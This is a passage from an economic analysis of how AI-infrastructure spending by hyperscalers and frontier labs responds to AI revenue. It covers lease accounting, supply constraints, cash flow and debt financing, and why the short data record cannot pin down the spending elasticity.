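Some steps overlap, since a company can order chips during construction, but most of the spending is still recorded late. Alphabet puts about 65 percent of its infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and 35 percent into data centres, according to Fitzgerald. If the same split applies to a one-gigawatt site that costs $38 billion, the buildings cost about $13 billion and the equipment $25 billion. If the company decides to build in January 2026 and construction takes two years, it records under $7 billion in each of 2026 and 2027 and the other $25 billion when the servers arrive in 2028. The first year's spending therefore shows only about a sixth of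 the company's response to whatever prompted the decision.

Cutting investment can be quicker than increasing it, because a company needs a finished building before it can use more chips. In July, Microsoft (2026) told investors that if demand weakened it could slow its purchases of processors, which have short lead times and make up most of its capital expenditure.

Leases further complicate the timing. A company records the full value of a finance lease as capital expenditure on the day the lease starts, but never counts an operating lease as capital expenditure. At the end of September, Alphabet had $152 billion of leases and similar obligations that had not yet started. The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026) reports commitments of a similar size at Microsoft.

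The dividing line between the two kinds of lease can also move. In April, Microsoft (2026) said it would invest roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026. In July it lowered the figure to $175 billion because it had raised the estimated life of its data centres from 15 to 25 years. Its investment plans had not changed. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so many future leases will count as operating leases. This $15 billion accounting change was three times as large as the cut Microsoft made in October because of late deliveries.

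### Whether lead times have slowed the labs

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a lab's compute adds about a year of lead time, the gap between planning an expansion and using it. The figure comes from a rough line through six estimates. A lab that rents less than $30 million of chips hardly waits, while one that needs $300 billion of compute would have to wait four or five years for a new chip factory. The difference is about four and a half years over four tenfold increases.

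The individual estimates vary widely. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but Meta's Hyperion is likely to take four or five years. Epoch AI also says that each tenfold step may add only four months, and in the same passage it puts its own estimate at eight months, not a year.

OpenAI had more than $15 billion of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035, because investors would wait to see what each expansion earned before paying for the next, and these waits would add up.

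OpenAI has so far grown faster than even the forecast that assumes no delays. At 2.2-fold growth, its spending would rise from $15 billion in 2025 to $33 billion in 2026, but the company plans to spend $50 billion. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power had grown about fourfold a year and would probably do so again in 2026.

This evidence weakens the part of the argument about investors more than the part about construction. Lenders financed Lake Mariner before anyone knew what Anthropic's previous expansion would earn. But labs have also expanded by renting machines that other companies had already built, which takes almost no time. Growth may still slow. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts at the end of 2027, as its internal forecast roughly implies, its power capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before.

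Installation has become faster. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in May 2025 and weeks by the end of that year. Microsoft nearly halved the time between receiving new AI chips and using them in its largest regions. But saving a month or two makes little difference to a two-year project.

### Chips, memory and power

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 on more capacity and that customers were still asking for more. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and a shortage of packaging capacity delays finished chips even when there are plenty of processors.

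Memory accounts for 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Part of that increase may reflect newer designs that use more memory. But 陆 (2026) reports in *微软最新财报出炉* that Microsoft's finance chief named higher memory and storage costs when she explained the company's third-quarter spending.

Power limits where companies can build. A site with a large grid connection, permits and equipment is much more valuable than undeveloped land, and few developers have one. Anthropic and Fluidstack therefore spread 1.43 gigawatts over five projects, the largest 430 megawatts, so that several developers could prepare sites at once. Microsoft has been adding about a gigawatt each quarter, but in April it expected shortages to last through at least 2026.

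### When supply sets the total

When supply is limited, recorded spending equals the smaller of what companies want to buy and what suppliers can deliver. Suppose AI companies spend $100 billion a year and want to raise spending in proportion to revenue, which is a response of 1. Suppose also that suppliers can deliver at most $132 billion of data centres and chips next year at current prices.

| Growth in revenue | Wanted spending | Recorded spending | Recorded response |
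| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 percent | $120 billion | $120 billion | 1.0 |
| 100 percent | $200 billion | $132 billion | 0.4 |
| 200 percent | $300 billion | $132 billion | 0.25 |

When revenue doubles, the recorded response is ln(1.32) / ln(2), or 0.4, and $68 billion of orders go on the waiting list. The companies behave the same way in every row. Once demand exceeds the supply limit, a larger surprise produces a smaller recorded response, because the extra demand lengthens the waiting list without adding any machines. If suppliers expand to $200 billion the following year, spending rises by half even if revenue doesn't change, which makes yearly data hard to interpret.

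Because supply was limited, the 2026 guidance probably understates how much the four largest hyperscalers wanted to raise spending in response to revenue. Their plans rose by only 0.16 to 0.20 percent for each percent of unexpected lab revenue, but at least Microsoft was short of capacity throughout. It is unknown how much more the companies would have bought.

### More dollars for the same machines

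But scarcity also raises prices, which increases recorded spending. In the example where revenue doubles, suppliers might charge 25 percent more for the same machines. Spending would then be $165 billion and the recorded response 0.72. If prices rose by 52 percent, the companies would spend the whole $200 billion they had budgeted, and the recorded response would be 1. The number of machines would be the same in all three cases, so the response measured in compute would still be 0.4.

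Prices rose substantially in 2026. Microsoft attributed about $25 billion of its original $190 billion plan to more expensive components, which means that higher prices raised the cost of the same purchases by about 15 percent, from about $165 billion. Epoch AI found that the hourly price of renting an AI chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of the year.

The accounting change and the higher prices both affect the within-year response calculated from the hyperscalers' guidance. Without the change in Microsoft's leases, the four firms' July total would have been $748 billion, and the response including Microsoft would be about 0.24 rather than 0.20. Removing the $25 billion for components lowers it to 0.18. These figures still depend on an outsider's estimate of what Microsoft planned in January.

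Over a longer period, price increases offset some of the usual improvement in hardware. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. If machines cost 15 percent more than they otherwise would, a dollar buys only about 13 percent more computing than a year earlier. The four hyperscalers spent 84 percent more in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. If Microsoft's 15 percent applied to all of them, their purchases grew by about 60 percent at constant prices. A forecaster predicting compute should therefore divide spending by a price index before estimating ε, or estimate the response in chips instead of dollars.

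### Spending more than operations bring in

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure would exceed their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment, around the third quarter. It fitted exponential trends to quarterly accounts from the second quarter of 2023 on. Capital expenditure was growing about 70 percent a year and operating cash flow about 23 percent. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier could move the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters, and a seasonal adjustment delayed it by about a quarter.

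The projection was right. The five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion from operations (Ehsan, 2026, *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*). Their capital spending had not exceeded their operating cash flow in any earlier year since the data began in 2011.

The forecasts for individual companies were less accurate:

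| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About mid-2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |

The free cash flow figures come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*. Free cash flow at Alphabet and Meta turned negative well ahead of trend, though a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of chips for sale made Alphabet's quarter look worse. Amazon's free cash flow fell most steeply. Its twelve-month total was still $1.2 billion in the first quarter (The Next Web, 2026) but had fallen to −$42.4 billion by September.

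The companies first saved money by cutting share buybacks, which fell from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion in the first nine months of the year. Little remains to cut, so most further growth will need outside money. Advisor Perspectives (2026) puts the five companies' debt issuance at $136 billion in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026, with borrowing costs rising. Alphabet also raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and in October Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017.

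How long this can continue depends on how fast capital expenditure and cash flow grow. At the pace of the first nine months, the five companies would spend about $740 billion in 2026 and generate about $725 billion in cash. If both trends continued, the gap would be roughly $370 billion in 2027 and more than $1 trillion in 2028. Borrowing at the rate of early 2026, about $400 billion a year, would cover the 2027 gap but well under half of the 2028 gap. S&P Global Ratings expects negative free cash flow at six large builders in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery only by 2029. Such a recovery would require capital expenditure to grow more slowly than cash flow for a time, so S&P evidently doesn't expect capital expenditure to keep growing 70 percent a year.

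Like OpenAI, hyperscalers that need outside money may have to cut their spending if bad news frightens investors. Meta's shares fell 7 percent after it raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range and gave no figure for 2027. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, argues that the boom now depends on continued funding from capital markets. But Meta still had more than $82 billion in cash and securities, so it could keep spending despite one bad day in the market.

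### The debt behind Anthropic's chips

Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier labs' compute. Of the nearly $50 billion of debt it examines, $34.5 billion is for more than a gigawatt of Google's chips. Lenders agreed to this whole sum in advance but release it in about 16 stages, as the racks arrive. They expect to have paid out around $24 billion by summer 2027.

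Broadcom promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt. Most of that, $24 billion, pays 5.75 percent interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's support pays 8.5 percent, partly because its lenders are repaid last. If the $24 billion had also cost 8.5 percent, the extra interest would have been about $660 million a year, less than 2 percent of Anthropic's compute bill at its third-quarter rate, so higher interest alone would hardly have stopped the project. But the figures don't show whether anyone would have lent Anthropic $24 billion without Broadcom's support.

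Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts of capacity for frontier labs through 2028 with similar deals. Broadcom's maximum loss on the first deal is reportedly $29 billion. Twenty such deals would expose it to as much as $580 billion, less whatever the labs had already repaid. Google backs the rent on the data centres, and its parent company now spends more than its operations bring in. Forkast reports that Anthropic's chip-lease debt later reached $71 billion within two months, so lenders were still willing to lend at that scale.

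By contrast, a report by The Information on a panel of finance and sales executives calls capital, rather than compute, the main bottleneck. It cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that each gigawatt costs up to $50 billion, and a forecast that meeting demand would require almost $7 trillion by 2030. The executives came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, specialist cloud companies with much weaker finances than Google or Microsoft. Both views can be right, because a shortage of credit would affect such companies long before it affected a lab backed by two rich suppliers.

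### A larger share of existing compute

The labs' computing power can outgrow the world's stock of AI chips for longer if they now use only a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how many of the chips already sold were running. Companies had bought the equivalent of about 20 million H100 chips by then, but only 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, and 12 million if it takes six.

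If the two labs start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. Until then, the labs can use extra revenue to buy compute that would otherwise have gone to other users, so their spending can respond much more strongly than the world's.

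Once the labs have little compute left to take from other users, their own compute can grow only about as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling the labs' compute every year would then require capital expenditure to more than double annually from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, even with better chips. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The labs' compute could still increase without such a boom, since even flat spending adds new and better chips to the existing stock each year, but a value of ε estimated from their recent growth would no longer apply.

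## Why the short history does not pin down the response

Even if every published figure were exact and suppliers could deliver everything at once, the record since 2022 would fit a wide range of values for ε. Econometricians call this a failure of identification, meaning that the data can't, even in principle, single out one value of a parameter.

### When both series grow steadily

In 2025 Anthropic's compute spending grew about fourfold and its revenue run rate ninefold, which is growth of 1.39 and 2.20 in natural logarithms. Suppose log spending would have risen by some amount b that year even with flat revenue, because of rivalry, cheap credit or faith in bigger models. Then

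2.20ε + b = 1.39.

This is one equation with two unknowns, so every row below fits the year perfectly:

| ε | b | Spending if revenue had stayed flat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.39 | Fourfold growth |
| 0.3 | 0.73 | Twofold growth |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 34 percent growth |
| 0.63 | 0 | No change |
| 1 | −0.81 | A fall of about 55 percent |

The row with the naive growth ratio of 0.63 assumes b = 0, and the year's figures give no reason to prefer it to the other rows. The value of b could even be negative, for instance if better software would have let the lab do the same work with fewer chips.

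More years of data don't help if both series keep growing at the same rates. Three such years give 6.60ε + 3b = 4.17, which is the same equation multiplied by three. We can estimate ε only from departures from steady growth, and so far these have been small. When Epoch AI fitted constant exponential growth to the labs' reported run rates, starting from $1 billion, the trend accounted for 99 percent of the variation at OpenAI and 98 percent at Anthropic. If the reports are spread evenly along each trend, they typically differ from it by roughly 9 percent at either company. Epoch AI had allowed for errors of about 30 percent in the reports for 2023 and 2024, so reporting errors alone could explain these differences.

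The same ambiguity affects β. Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, a study of AI and renewable energy, use AI investment as a stand-in for what the market will pay for capability. They write investment as θx^λ, where x is a benchmark score, θ is the size of the market and λ is the number they want. If the market grows while scores rise, the slope of log investment on log score is

λ + Δlog θ / Δlog x

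instead of λ. Gui and Dai conclude that the market's expansion between 2023 and 2025 biases their slopes upward. Anthropic's ratio of 0.63 likewise equals ε + b/2.20.

Accurate forecasts don't establish the size of the response either. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* projected $770 billion of capex for 2026 by extending the 70 percent yearly growth since that release, which was more than company statements and analysts implied at the time. The extrapolation, which includes no feedback from revenue, gave $155.1 billion for the first quarter. The five companies spent $156.1 billion, according to Epoch AI, a difference of less than 1 percent.

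This accuracy is evidence against an immediate response. The labs' combined run rate roughly doubled in that quarter, while growth at the 2025 pace would have raised it by 47 percent. If the hyperscalers had responded to the difference within the quarter with ε = 0.5, they would have spent about $181 billion. But few people would expect such a fast response, because data centres take a year or two to build. A model with ε = 0.5 and a one-year delay would have forecast almost the same first-quarter spending as the trend did.

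### When spending and revenue cause each other

A regression of log spending on log revenue finds the line that best predicts one from the other. With enough data, its slope tends to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of revenue. The two equations of the loop, s = εr + u and r = φs + v, determine what that slope will be. Suppose the shocks to spending (u) and to revenue (v) are independent, with variances σu² and σv². The levels at which spending and revenue settle then give

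Cov(s, r) = (εσv² + φσu²) / (1 − εφ)²

Var(r) = (σv² + φ²σu²) / (1 − εφ)²

and the slope tends to

(εσv² + φσu²) / (σv² + φ²σu²).

With ε = 0.5, φ = 1 and equal variances, the regression gives 1.5/2, or 0.75. It overstates the response by 50% because changes in spending caused some of the changes in revenue. A forecaster who believed the 0.75 would also expect the loop to multiply an outside change in spending by four, when the true multiplier is two.

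The formula is a weighted average of ε and 1/φ. If nearly all the shocks hit revenue, the slope is close to ε. If nearly all of them hit spending, it is close to 1/φ and contains almost no information about ε. Very different values of ε can therefore produce the same slope. With φ = 1, each of these combinations gives 0.75:

| True ε | Variance of spending shocks divided by variance of revenue shocks |
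| --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 3 |

A longer series would measure the 0.75 more precisely but would not show which row is true, because the data supply only three numbers (the two variances and the covariance) and the model has four unknowns (ε, φ, σu² and σv²).

Both kinds of shock occurred in 2026. Coding agents raised revenue, while spending plans also changed for other reasons. Fitzgerald quotes Amazon as attributing the $20 billion increase in its 2026 plan to the higher cost of memory. Alphabet attributed its July increase mainly to faster delivery of capacity. The within-year response calculated from the guidance of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta is 0.16, but it falls to 0.10 without Amazon's increase and to about 0.05 without Alphabet's July increase as well. Excluding both increases may remove too much, since Alphabet wanted the capacity to meet growing demand,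 and demand for AI presumably helped raise the price of memory.

Errors in the revenue figures bias the slope downward. If random errors have the same variance as true revenue once the trend is removed, they halve the slope from 0.75 to about 0.38, which is below the true 0.5. An analyst who doesn't know the size of both biases can't treat the estimated slope as an upper or lower limit on ε.

### When spending comes before its cause

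Companies buy compute for the revenue they expect, so spending can rise before the revenue that prompted it. This makes timing an unreliable way to separate the two directions of causation, though it is commonly used on the assumption that causes come first. For example, a lab with an ε of 0.5 that foresees a 50 percent rise in revenue a year ahead would increase its spending before the revenue arrives, even if spending had no effect on revenue.

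| Year | Change in revenue | Change in spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | +22% |
| 3 | +50% | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

A regression of spending growth on the previous year's revenue growth would show no positive response. A regression of revenue growth on the previous year's spending growth would give an elasticity of 2. An analyst who inferred causation from the timing would conclude that ε is zero and φ is 2, although the true values are 0.5 and zero.

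Expected price increases can also bring spending forward. IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026) quotes a market analyst who thinks data-centre owners may have made some purchases early, before price increases they expected later in 2026. If they did, spending would be higher in the first half of the year and lower afterwards, regardless of changes in revenue.

The natural remedy is to relate spending to the revenue that companies expected when they placed their orders, which changes the estimate a good deal. For 2026, OpenAI budgeted for revenue growth of 2.2-fold and Anthropic for at most fourfold. OpenAI's compute spending will probably grow threefold this year, and Anthropic's grew 4.3-fold over the first nine months. Dividing the difference between the two labs' log spending growth by the difference in their budgeted log revenue growth gives a response of 0.6. OpenAI's actual revenue is on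 course to grow about 2.7-fold and Anthropic's about 11.5-fold, and using those figures instead gives 0.25.

Two companies are far too few for an estimate, since a line always fits two points exactly. But the response implied by the same spending is more than twice as large when the spending is compared with budgets rather than results. Labs seldom publish their budgets, and a lab may have more than one set of expectations, as OpenAI did for 2026.

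### How few observations there are

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives seven annual totals, from $97 billion in 2020 to $777 billion in 2026. OpenAI earned only $28 million in 2022, so at most five of those years provide evidence of how investment responds to AI revenue.

Allowing for an independent trend makes the shortage of data worse, because the estimate then depends on changes in growth rates. Between 2024 and 2025, the hyperscalers' log spending in Vanguard's series rose by 0.55, and the log of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose by about 1.52. If the labs take in $88 billion this year, the rises between 2025 and 2026 are 0.62 and 1.61. Spending growth then increased by 0.08 and revenue growth by 0.09, which gives an ε of about 0.9. But changing the 2026 revenue figure by less than 5 percent in either direction gives very different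 estimates, 0.6 if the labs take in $92 billion and 1.8 if they take in $84 billion.

Gui and Dai ran a regression of this kind on capability and reported how uncertain it is. For the United States, China and the European Union, they regressed the log of AI investment on the log of the best regional score on MMMU, a test that combines text and images. Each regression has one observation a year from 2023 to 2025:

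| Region | Percentage rise in investment for a 1 percent higher score | 95 percent confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 3.46 | −19.3 to 26.2 |
| China | 3.19 | −34.6 to 41.0 |
| European Union | 1.98 | −11.1 to 15.0 |

The intervals are so wide because fitting a line uses two of the three observations, leaving one to estimate the error. With one spare observation, a 95 percent interval extends 12.7 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with about two in a large sample. With five annual observations, it would extend 3.2 standard errors.

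The data points are also doubtful. Gui and Dai took China's 2025 investment from an alternative source, which they checked against an estimate built partly from company disclosures, and they inferred the EU's first score from a different test. Scores near the top of MMMU's range understate recent progress, which makes the slopes too steep. MMMU is also multiple-choice, so guessing alone gives a score near 25, and measuring scores from that level makes the slopes considerably smaller. Gui and Dai use the estimates only as starting points for scenarios.

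Quarterly data offer more points but not much more information. From the second quarter of 2023, just after GPT-4's release, to the third quarter of 2026 there are 14. If spending is above its trend in one quarter, however, it will probably be above it in the next, and so will revenue. When the departures of both series carry over with a correlation of ρ, n quarters are worth roughly

n(1 − ρ²) / (1 + ρ²)

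independent observations for estimating the slope. With ρ = 0.8, the 14 quarters are worth about three.

The five hyperscalers' spending decisions also influence one another, so their data contain less information than data from five independent companies would. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes their capital expenditure as partly defensive, because a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. One company's decision to build then gives the others a reason to build. If the correlation between any two companies' spending shocks is 0.7, averaging across all five reduces the noise only as much as averaging across 1.3 independent companies.

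### When the response itself changes

All these calculations assume a constant ε. In Davidson's model, spending growth jumps when AI passes a threshold. Companies may also respond differently once they depend on lenders, or cut spending more slowly after bad news than they raise it after good news.

An analyst who found a break in the spending trend could not tell from the break alone whether ε or the independent trend b had changed. If the labs' revenue grows 4.6-fold a year and ε rises from 0.3 to 0.5, log spending grows about 0.31 a year faster. An increase of 0.31 in b would have the same effect. The break would also be hard to find, since 0.31 a year is only 0.08 a quarter. The five hyperscalers' spending rose 11 percent in the first quarter of 2026, on Epoch AI's measure, and the four largest companies' spending rose 29 percent in the second, on Fitzgerald's. Log growth in those two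 quarters differed by 0.15, almost twice the quarterly effect of the break.

Epoch AI's test of Anthropic's revenue gives an idea of what such short series can detect. It compared a single exponential trend with one that could change slope once. The Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, favoured the trend with a break by 7 to 1. In that version, the break came in July 2025 and revenue then grew sevenfold a year, compared with about tenfold for the single trend. With even prior odds, that leaves a one-in-eight chance that there was no break.

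The new trend stopped giving accurate forecasts within a few months. Growth of sevenfold a year from $9 billion at the end of 2025 would have brought Anthropic's run rate to about $15 billion by the end of March, but in early April the company announced more than $30 billion. The slowdown in late 2025 may have been real, but it did not last. A change in ε is harder to detect than a change in revenue growth, because ε relates two noisy series and Epoch AI's test needed only one.

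There is hardly any data on how investment responds to some possible changes. Epoch AI fitted its trends for capital expenditure and operating cash flow to 12 quarters, all from before the hyperscalers' combined spending overtook their cash flow. The group as a whole has needed outside money to keep building in at most a few quarters so far. The two labs' combined annual revenue has never fallen, so there are no observations of how investment responds to a fall.

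### What different shocks can measure

To estimate ε, an analyst needs an instrument, which is an event that changes revenue and affects spending only through revenue. Suppose the instrument adds z to v, the outside causes of revenue. After all the feedback, log revenue changes by z/(1 − εφ) and log spending by εz/(1 − εφ). Dividing the second change by the first gives ε exactly, because the feedback multiplier 1/(1 − εφ) cancels.

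Even a perfect natural experiment with chip supply would measure how much revenue compute brings in, and would not directly measure how strongly revenue moves spending. An AI lab doesn't cause memory chip shortages or export controls, but these events affect the spending equation through u. A shock to u changes log spending by u/(1 − εφ) and log revenue by φu/(1 − εφ), so dividing the change in log revenue by the change in log spending gives φ, the return effect.

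Knowing φ would still help, because it reduces the four unknowns to three. The analyst could subtract φs from r, which leaves v, and use v as the instrument. But the result is very sensitive to errors in φ. In the earlier example, with a true ε of 0.5 and a true φ of 1, an analyst who used other values of φ would get these answers:

| Value of φ used | Resulting estimate of ε |
| --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.63 |
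| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0 |

The method also fails if u and v are related, which could easily happen if a popular new model brings in customers and impresses investors at the same time.

Shortages do provide some evidence that compute limits revenue. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, recounts that the Chinese lab Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and then had to stop taking new subscriptions temporarily because it lacked the capacity to serve them. More compute would presumably have raised its revenue immediately.

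Export controls are a less clean shock than they seem. Taboga cites technical commentary that attributes R1's low cost partly to engineers' ingenuity in working around American chip controls. If the controls made Chinese labs more efficient, the controls changed v as well as u. Revenue would then fall by less than the loss of chips alone would imply, and a study based on the controls would underestimate φ.

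### Model releases as surprises

A rival's new model can suddenly change a company's prospects, so several studies use such releases as outside shocks. Most measure share prices, because these react within days.

Taboga compares the market's reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. The Nasdaq 100 index fell by 3.0 percent in the first case and 3.1 percent in the second, but different companies bore the losses:

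| Share or index | DeepSeek R1, January 24–27, 2025 | Kimi K3, July 15–17, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |

Investors seem to have read R1 as news about how many chips AI would need. Kimi K3 cost about as much to use as other leading models, so investors mainly learned from its release that there was another strong competitor. A regression that treats the two releases as capability surprises of equal size would combine shocks that could push spending in opposite directions.

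Other news also moved prices in both periods. Companies were reporting earnings each time, and in July 2026 chip stocks were falling generally while the war between the United States and Iran escalated again. These events could have exaggerated the effect of the releases or hidden part of it, so Taboga does not treat the returns even as upper bounds on the effect. Demand for AI chips did not decline in the eighteen months after R1, even though Nvidia's share price had fallen.

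*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) handles part of this problem by comparing companies over the same days. American companies with high exposure to generative AI before DeepSeek's release earned an abnormal return 1.2 percent higher than companies with low exposure. An abnormal return is the part of a share's return that general market movements don't explain. The gain was larger for companies with tight finances, which fits the idea that a free model lowers the cost of adopting AI. But these companies are AI's customers, so their gain in value is some evidence of demand for cheap AI and little evidence of how much the hyperscalers or labs will build.

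Ordinary releases by rivals might provide a better instrument. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) followed 176 paid model versions week by week on the OpenRouter marketplace. A typical leading version lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer versions from other developers took about four-fifths of what it lost. The older version's abilities had not changed, and developers rarely change a version's price. A rival's release therefore reduces a lab's revenue for a reason unrelated to the lab's own spending that month.

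A rival's release can affect a lab's spending directly as well as through its revenue. Suppose the release takes away 10 percent of the lab's revenue, and ε is 0.5, so the lab would cut spending by 5 percent. If fear of falling behind leads the lab to add 8 percent, spending rises by 3 percent, and the instrument gives an ε of about −0.3. Even without this problem, the estimate would only show how one lab responds when customers move to another, and the industry could respond quite differently to a rise in total revenue. Zhang and colleagues use the releases to measure how quickly models lose value and don't estimate a spending response.

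### Comparing more and less exposed companies

A surprise that affects some companies more than others gives researchers many more observations than a national or industry total does. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, use this approach mainly to study hiring but also examine capital expenditure. The surprise they use is Anthropic's release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent, on September 29, 2025.

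They first estimate each company's exposure from how closely its weekly share return followed the growth of AI use on OpenRouter over the 26 weeks before the release, after allowing for market-wide movements. They call this the company's AI beta, which is unrelated to the β of the spending response. A separate agentic beta uses only the growth of tokens from responses in which a model calls an outside tool, for example to run code. They then compare each company's capital expenditure over three quarters after the release with the same quarters a year earlier.

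Among 1,323 companies, those with an AI beta one standard deviation higher had about 9.6 percent more capital expenditure, after controlling for industry and company characteristics. The 95 percent interval runs from roughly 5 to 15 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. Research and development spending had no clear relation to either beta.

This is the group's strongest statistical evidence that companies' investment is related to AI, but it is not an estimate of ε. The unit is a standard deviation of share-price sensitivity, and nobody knows what percentage of unexpected revenue that represents. The sample is also overwhelmingly ordinary listed companies, while a few hyperscalers do most of the spending that matters to an AI forecast.

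It is also doubtful that the release caused the difference. Claude Code 2.0 was news about agents, so companies exposed to agents should have changed their investment the most. But when the regression included both betas, the agentic beta had no significant effect, and the broad AI beta accounted for the whole relation. Companies with high AI betas may simply be those that were already building for AI and would have spent more anyway.

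Comparisons between companies also miss any response that all the companies share. If the release had led every company to invest 20 percent more, the regression would have given the same 9.6 percent, because it measures only differences between companies. The comparison misses more when companies copy one another. Suppose each of five hyperscalers raises spending by 0.3 percent for every 1 percent increase in its own revenue, and by a further 0.5 percent for every 1 percent by which the other four raise their spending on average. A comparison between the five would give a response of 0.27 percent for each 1 percent of revenue. But if revenue rose by 1 percent at all five, total spending would rise by 0.6 percent, because each company's increase would prompt more spending from the others.

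Comparing groups of companies can even produce an estimate with an unexpected sign. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) compares two groups of Chinese companies in the same industries before and after ChatGPT's release. Relative to the control group, the treated companies' score for AI rhetoric rose by 0.385, while their score for substantive investment fell by 0.215. The paper interprets this as "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate their use of AI to benefit from public excitement. Taken at face value, the fall in the investment score would imply that a large positive surprise reduces investment. It more likely describes companies with something to gain from talking about AI, and it doesn't show whether the two groups' total investment rose or fell.

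### Asking companies what they would do

A survey could avoid some of these problems by asking about the response directly. Existing spending forecasts don't do this. Analysts' estimates are close to the companies' guidance and have repeatedly risen along with it, as FactSet (2026) reports, so they add little independent information. Repeated increases also suggest that the first guidance tends to be cautious. If so, part of each upward revision would have happened without good news, and a response calculated from revisions would be too high.

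A single longer forecast of spending also doesn't show whether investment responds weakly to revenue or forecasters expect weak revenue. In Vanguard's chart, the consensus for hyperscaler spending rises only from about $1.1 trillion in 2027 to $1.2 trillion in 2030. If AI revenue grew by 50 percent a year over the same period, the ratio of log spending growth to log revenue growth would be only 0.07. But the forecasters may expect much slower revenue growth, or they may think the companies will by then have built enough capacity in advance.

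A useful survey would ask each company for two spending plans. For example, a company might expect to spend $200 billion in 2028 if its AI revenue meets the forecast, and $230 billion if revenue is 40 percent higher. Its ε would be ln(1.15)/ln(1.4), or about 0.4. Because the question fixes the size of the surprise and holds everything else constant, neither the shared trend nor the two-way causation affects the answer. The same survey could ask about a 40 percent shortfall, which has no precedent in the historical data.

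Managers would still be answering about situations they haven't faced. A hyperscaler negotiating with chip suppliers and lenders has reasons to sound committed to its plans. Its managers may also not know how they would react, especially if their decision depended on what the other four companies did.

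## Evidence from outside the short AI record

A forecaster who can't estimate ε from the AI record can still use economic theory, earlier booms, and responses that economists have measured in other industries. Each helps a little and relies on its own assumptions.

### Working backward from investment to beliefs

If companies invest sensibly, their spending shows what they expect to earn. Wachter and Wachter apply this idea to the hyperscalers' capital expenditure. They calculate how much more productive AI must have become for the spending to break even.

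Their model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Output in the AI sector is

Y = z^(1−α) K^α.

Here K is the stock of data centres and chips, z is productivity, and α is capital's share of output, which they set to one third. A company that maximises its value keeps adding capital until the last dollar's worth brings in just enough each year to cover its cost:

α(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ.

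The return that investors require, r, is 15 percent. The rate at which the equipment wears out or becomes obsolete, δ, is 25 percent, for a useful life of about four years. The last dollar of capital therefore has to bring in 40 cents a year. Solving for K gives the optimal stock,

K* = z(α/(r + δ))^(1/(1−α)).

The optimal stock is proportional to productivity. If productivity jumps by some factor and r and δ stay the same, desired capital rises by that factor too, because everything else in the formula cancels. The growth of the capital stock thus reveals the size of the jump, even to someone who doesn't know what return investors require. (The full condition also includes the chance of another jump in the following year, which Wachter and Wachter set to almost zero before 2028.)

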